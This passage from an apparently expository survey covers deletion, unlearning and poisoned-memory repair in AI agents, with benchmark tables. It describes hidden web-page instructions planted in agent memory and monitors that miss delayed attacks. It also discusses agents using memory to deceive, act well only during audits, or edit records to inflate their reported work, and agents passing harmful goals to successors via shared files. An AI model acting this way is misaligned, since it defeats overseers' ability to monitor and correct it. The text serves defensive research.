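| SimpleMem | 16.1 | 82.7 | 18.7 |

In most cases the request never led to a deletion. Naive RAG stores every message and searches for relevant ones later. It cannot delete anything, and it stored the request as another message. SimpleMem turns each stretch of conversation into notes and never edits them. LightMem updates its records only offline, after the dialogue.

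LangMem did delete facts, but it also lost some that no deletion request had mentioned, such as the user's street address. Its score of 20% overstates this loss, because LangMem also remembered facts poorly when there were no deletion requests. With a different model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it kept 74% of unrelated facts and forgot 40.6% of the targeted ones. Without a memory system, the same model tended to refuse too often. In 66 of the 81 cases where it failed to give an unrelated fact, it replied that it did not have that information.

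After requests to replace a fact, the old value usually remained in storage, and no system withstood more than 30.5% of the attempts to extract it. With the two stronger models, every system did give the new value at least 61.9% of the time. This would satisfy a user correcting an address but not someone hiding from a former partner.

### Weights, memory and tools

A fact deleted from an agent's notes may still be stored in its model's weights or available through search. In *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) study these three routes together. They took two models with eight billion weights that had been trained on information about TOFU's invented authors, made them forget ten of those authors, and then added a memory system, a search tool with a fixed collection of pages, or both. The scores given here measure how many words an answer shares with the reference answer,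 and are for Qwen3-8B, unlearned with a form of gradient ascent designed to keep the model's other predictions unchanged.

| Sources available | Forgotten authors | Other authors |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, before unlearning | 43.6 | 43.4 |
| Weights, after unlearning | 16.8 | 19.1 |
| Weights and memory | 30.1 | 48.8 |
| Weights and search | 14.9 | 18.7 |
| All three | 36.9 | 63.0 |

This version of Qwen had forgotten more than those unlearned with two other methods when judged by its weights alone, but it had forgotten the least when judged as a complete agent. Lin, Xu and colleagues conclude that memory can restore answers that unlearning removed from the weights.

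That is plausible, but their data don't establish it. The paper is inconsistent about what the memory contained, and one caption says that neither the memory nor the search pages held any record of the forgotten authors. If that is right, something else raised the score. For example, retrieved notes about other authors may have shown the model what a typical answer looks like, which would increase the number of shared words without restoring any facts. The low scores with the search tool don't show forgetting either, since Qwen often returned nothing when it had the tool. The Deep Ignorance models provide better evidence that supplied text can undo a deletion, because they could answer from an abstract in the prompt.

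Information can also move between an agent's notes and its model's weights. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this backflow in *Agentic Unlearning*. If an operator deletes a patient's diagnosis from the notes but the model also learned it in training, the agent may mention it in conversation and save it as a new note. If the operator removes it only from the weights, the agent will still read it in its notes, and later training on its conversations could put it back into the weights. Wang, Wang and colleagues therefore block and delete the records before changing the weights.

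Their method keeps entries that other, permitted records also support. This makes sense for an entry such as a hospital's name. It is riskier for a summary of several conversations, which can have plenty of permitted sources and still contain the diagnosis.

### Recovering from poisoned memory

When someone plants false or malicious content in an agent's memory, the operator usually doesn't know everything it affected. Lin, Hao and colleagues describe dependency-guided repair as an alternative to rolling back the whole memory. It traces what the agent derived from the bad entry, keeps whatever has independent support and redoes the rest. This loses fewer legitimate notes than a rollback, although some faults came back later in the work they review.

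They also describe a study of agents that learn new skills from their own past tasks. Removing the harmful skills recovered little of the performance the agents had lost. Also removing every skill derived from them recovered more, but not all of it.

How much a repair destroys depends on how the agent took its notes. LinEra uses cryptography to make everything derived from a deleted source unreadable. When each note drew on four turns, deleting 1% of the turns in a set of long conversations destroyed 3.8% of the notes, close to the 3.9% chance (1 − 0.99⁴) that at least one of four turns is deleted. The agent's score on questions about the conversations fell only from 31.8 to 30.7. When the agent summarised whole sessions instead, the same deletions destroyed 73.0% of the notes, and its score fell from 27.8 to 13.8. SISA and Ohrimenko's DeLLM also limit the loss from a deletion by making each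 piece depend on less data.

Because restoring a snapshot can bring back deleted information, Lin, Hao and colleagues require that a restored memory equal the old one minus everything that users have since deleted or made off limits. This is one of five requirements in their proposal for governing agents' memory. The others are that:

- every entry comes from an identified source that had permission to write it
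- an auditor can trace each entry back to its origin
- a search returns only what the person asking may see
- the chance that a probing question exposes deleted content stays below a limit fixed before the test

Requiring permission to write to memory would stop the hidden line on the supplier's page if the software correctly treated the page as untrusted text. The software must keep doing so after the agent has summarised the page, when the text's origin tends to get lost. Screening entries by their content is not a reliable substitute. Lin, Hao and colleagues cite work in which plain false statements got past the filters, while ranking untrusted sources lower also excluded some legitimate evidence.

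### Memory that people can take out

All of this is easier if the designers of an agent plan for deletion from the start. DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, was concerned with agents' memory of events they took part in. Such memory could help an agent deceive people over a long period, since it would have to keep track of what it had done and what it had told them. It could also let an agent work out when safety audits take place and behave well only then. DeChant proposes four principles:

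- People can understand the memories, either directly or through accurate summaries and answers to questions.
- Users can add and delete memories.
- The memories are in a format that lets users detach them from the rest of the system.
- The agent cannot edit its memories once it has stored them.

The third principle rules out storing memories of events in the weights, where deleting them would involve all the difficulties of machine unlearning. DeChant accepts that this restriction may make agents less capable than if memory were spread throughout the system, as it is in the human brain.

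The fourth principle prevents an agent from altering its memory to make its work look better. If its reward depends on a report that it compiles from memory, changing the memory may be easier than doing better work. Many current systems fall well short of this principle, because a language model decides what to store and what to overwrite. The principle also complicates requests like those in BEMULA, where the user tells the agent to forget. Under DeChant's principles, the user, or software acting for the user, would have to delete the memory.

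DeChant also gives a reason why this kind of erasure may work better than deleting general knowledge. An agent with internet access can look up virology again but not what it did last Tuesday, so its own history is the information that people can most easily keep from it. This assumes that the agent can't save records anywhere else. Lin, Hao and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave agents harmful goals through their instructions and then switched off the memory system. Some of the agents still passed the goals on to their successors through shared files.

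Deleting an agent's memories can also destroy evidence. DeChant wants people to use these memories to monitor what agents do and find out why. If the memory were detachable, an operator could remove the records of an incident from the agent and keep them for investigators. A user who wants their medical history erased would probably not accept this, because the operator would still have the data.

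### Who notices, and when

Every method for agents described here begins when someone asks for a deletion. If the target is an instruction hidden in a web page, the user is unlikely to ask, because they never saw the page. Yao and colleagues expect a detector or an operator to make the request after the agent has read the instruction and moved on. Their method requires the target to be identified first, and they did not test how often a detector would find it.

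The later a detector flags the instruction, the more steps the agent has to repeat. If the instruction enters at step 70 and the detector flags it at step 72, the agent has to repeat three steps. That number rises to 31 if the detector flags it at step 100, and to 931 at step 1,000. In the meantime the agent may have sent emails, paid bills and changed files, and repeating the steps can't undo those actions. An operator who suspects a problem should therefore halt the agent before deciding what to delete.

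Persistent memory can also let weeks pass between the cause of an attack and its effect. Lin, Hao and colleagues point out that a monitor which examines one exchange at a time cannot connect the two. Nothing bad has happened yet when the agent reads the page, and by the time it sends the invoice, it is following what looks like its own note.

Bing's limit cleared every conversation on schedule, so nobody had to notice a fault first. An operator could likewise start each agent task with an empty context, which would confine a fault in the session to a single task. Removing a bad note from persistent memory would require clearing the notes on schedule too, or at least every note that no person has checked, and the agent would then forget most of what its users want it to remember.
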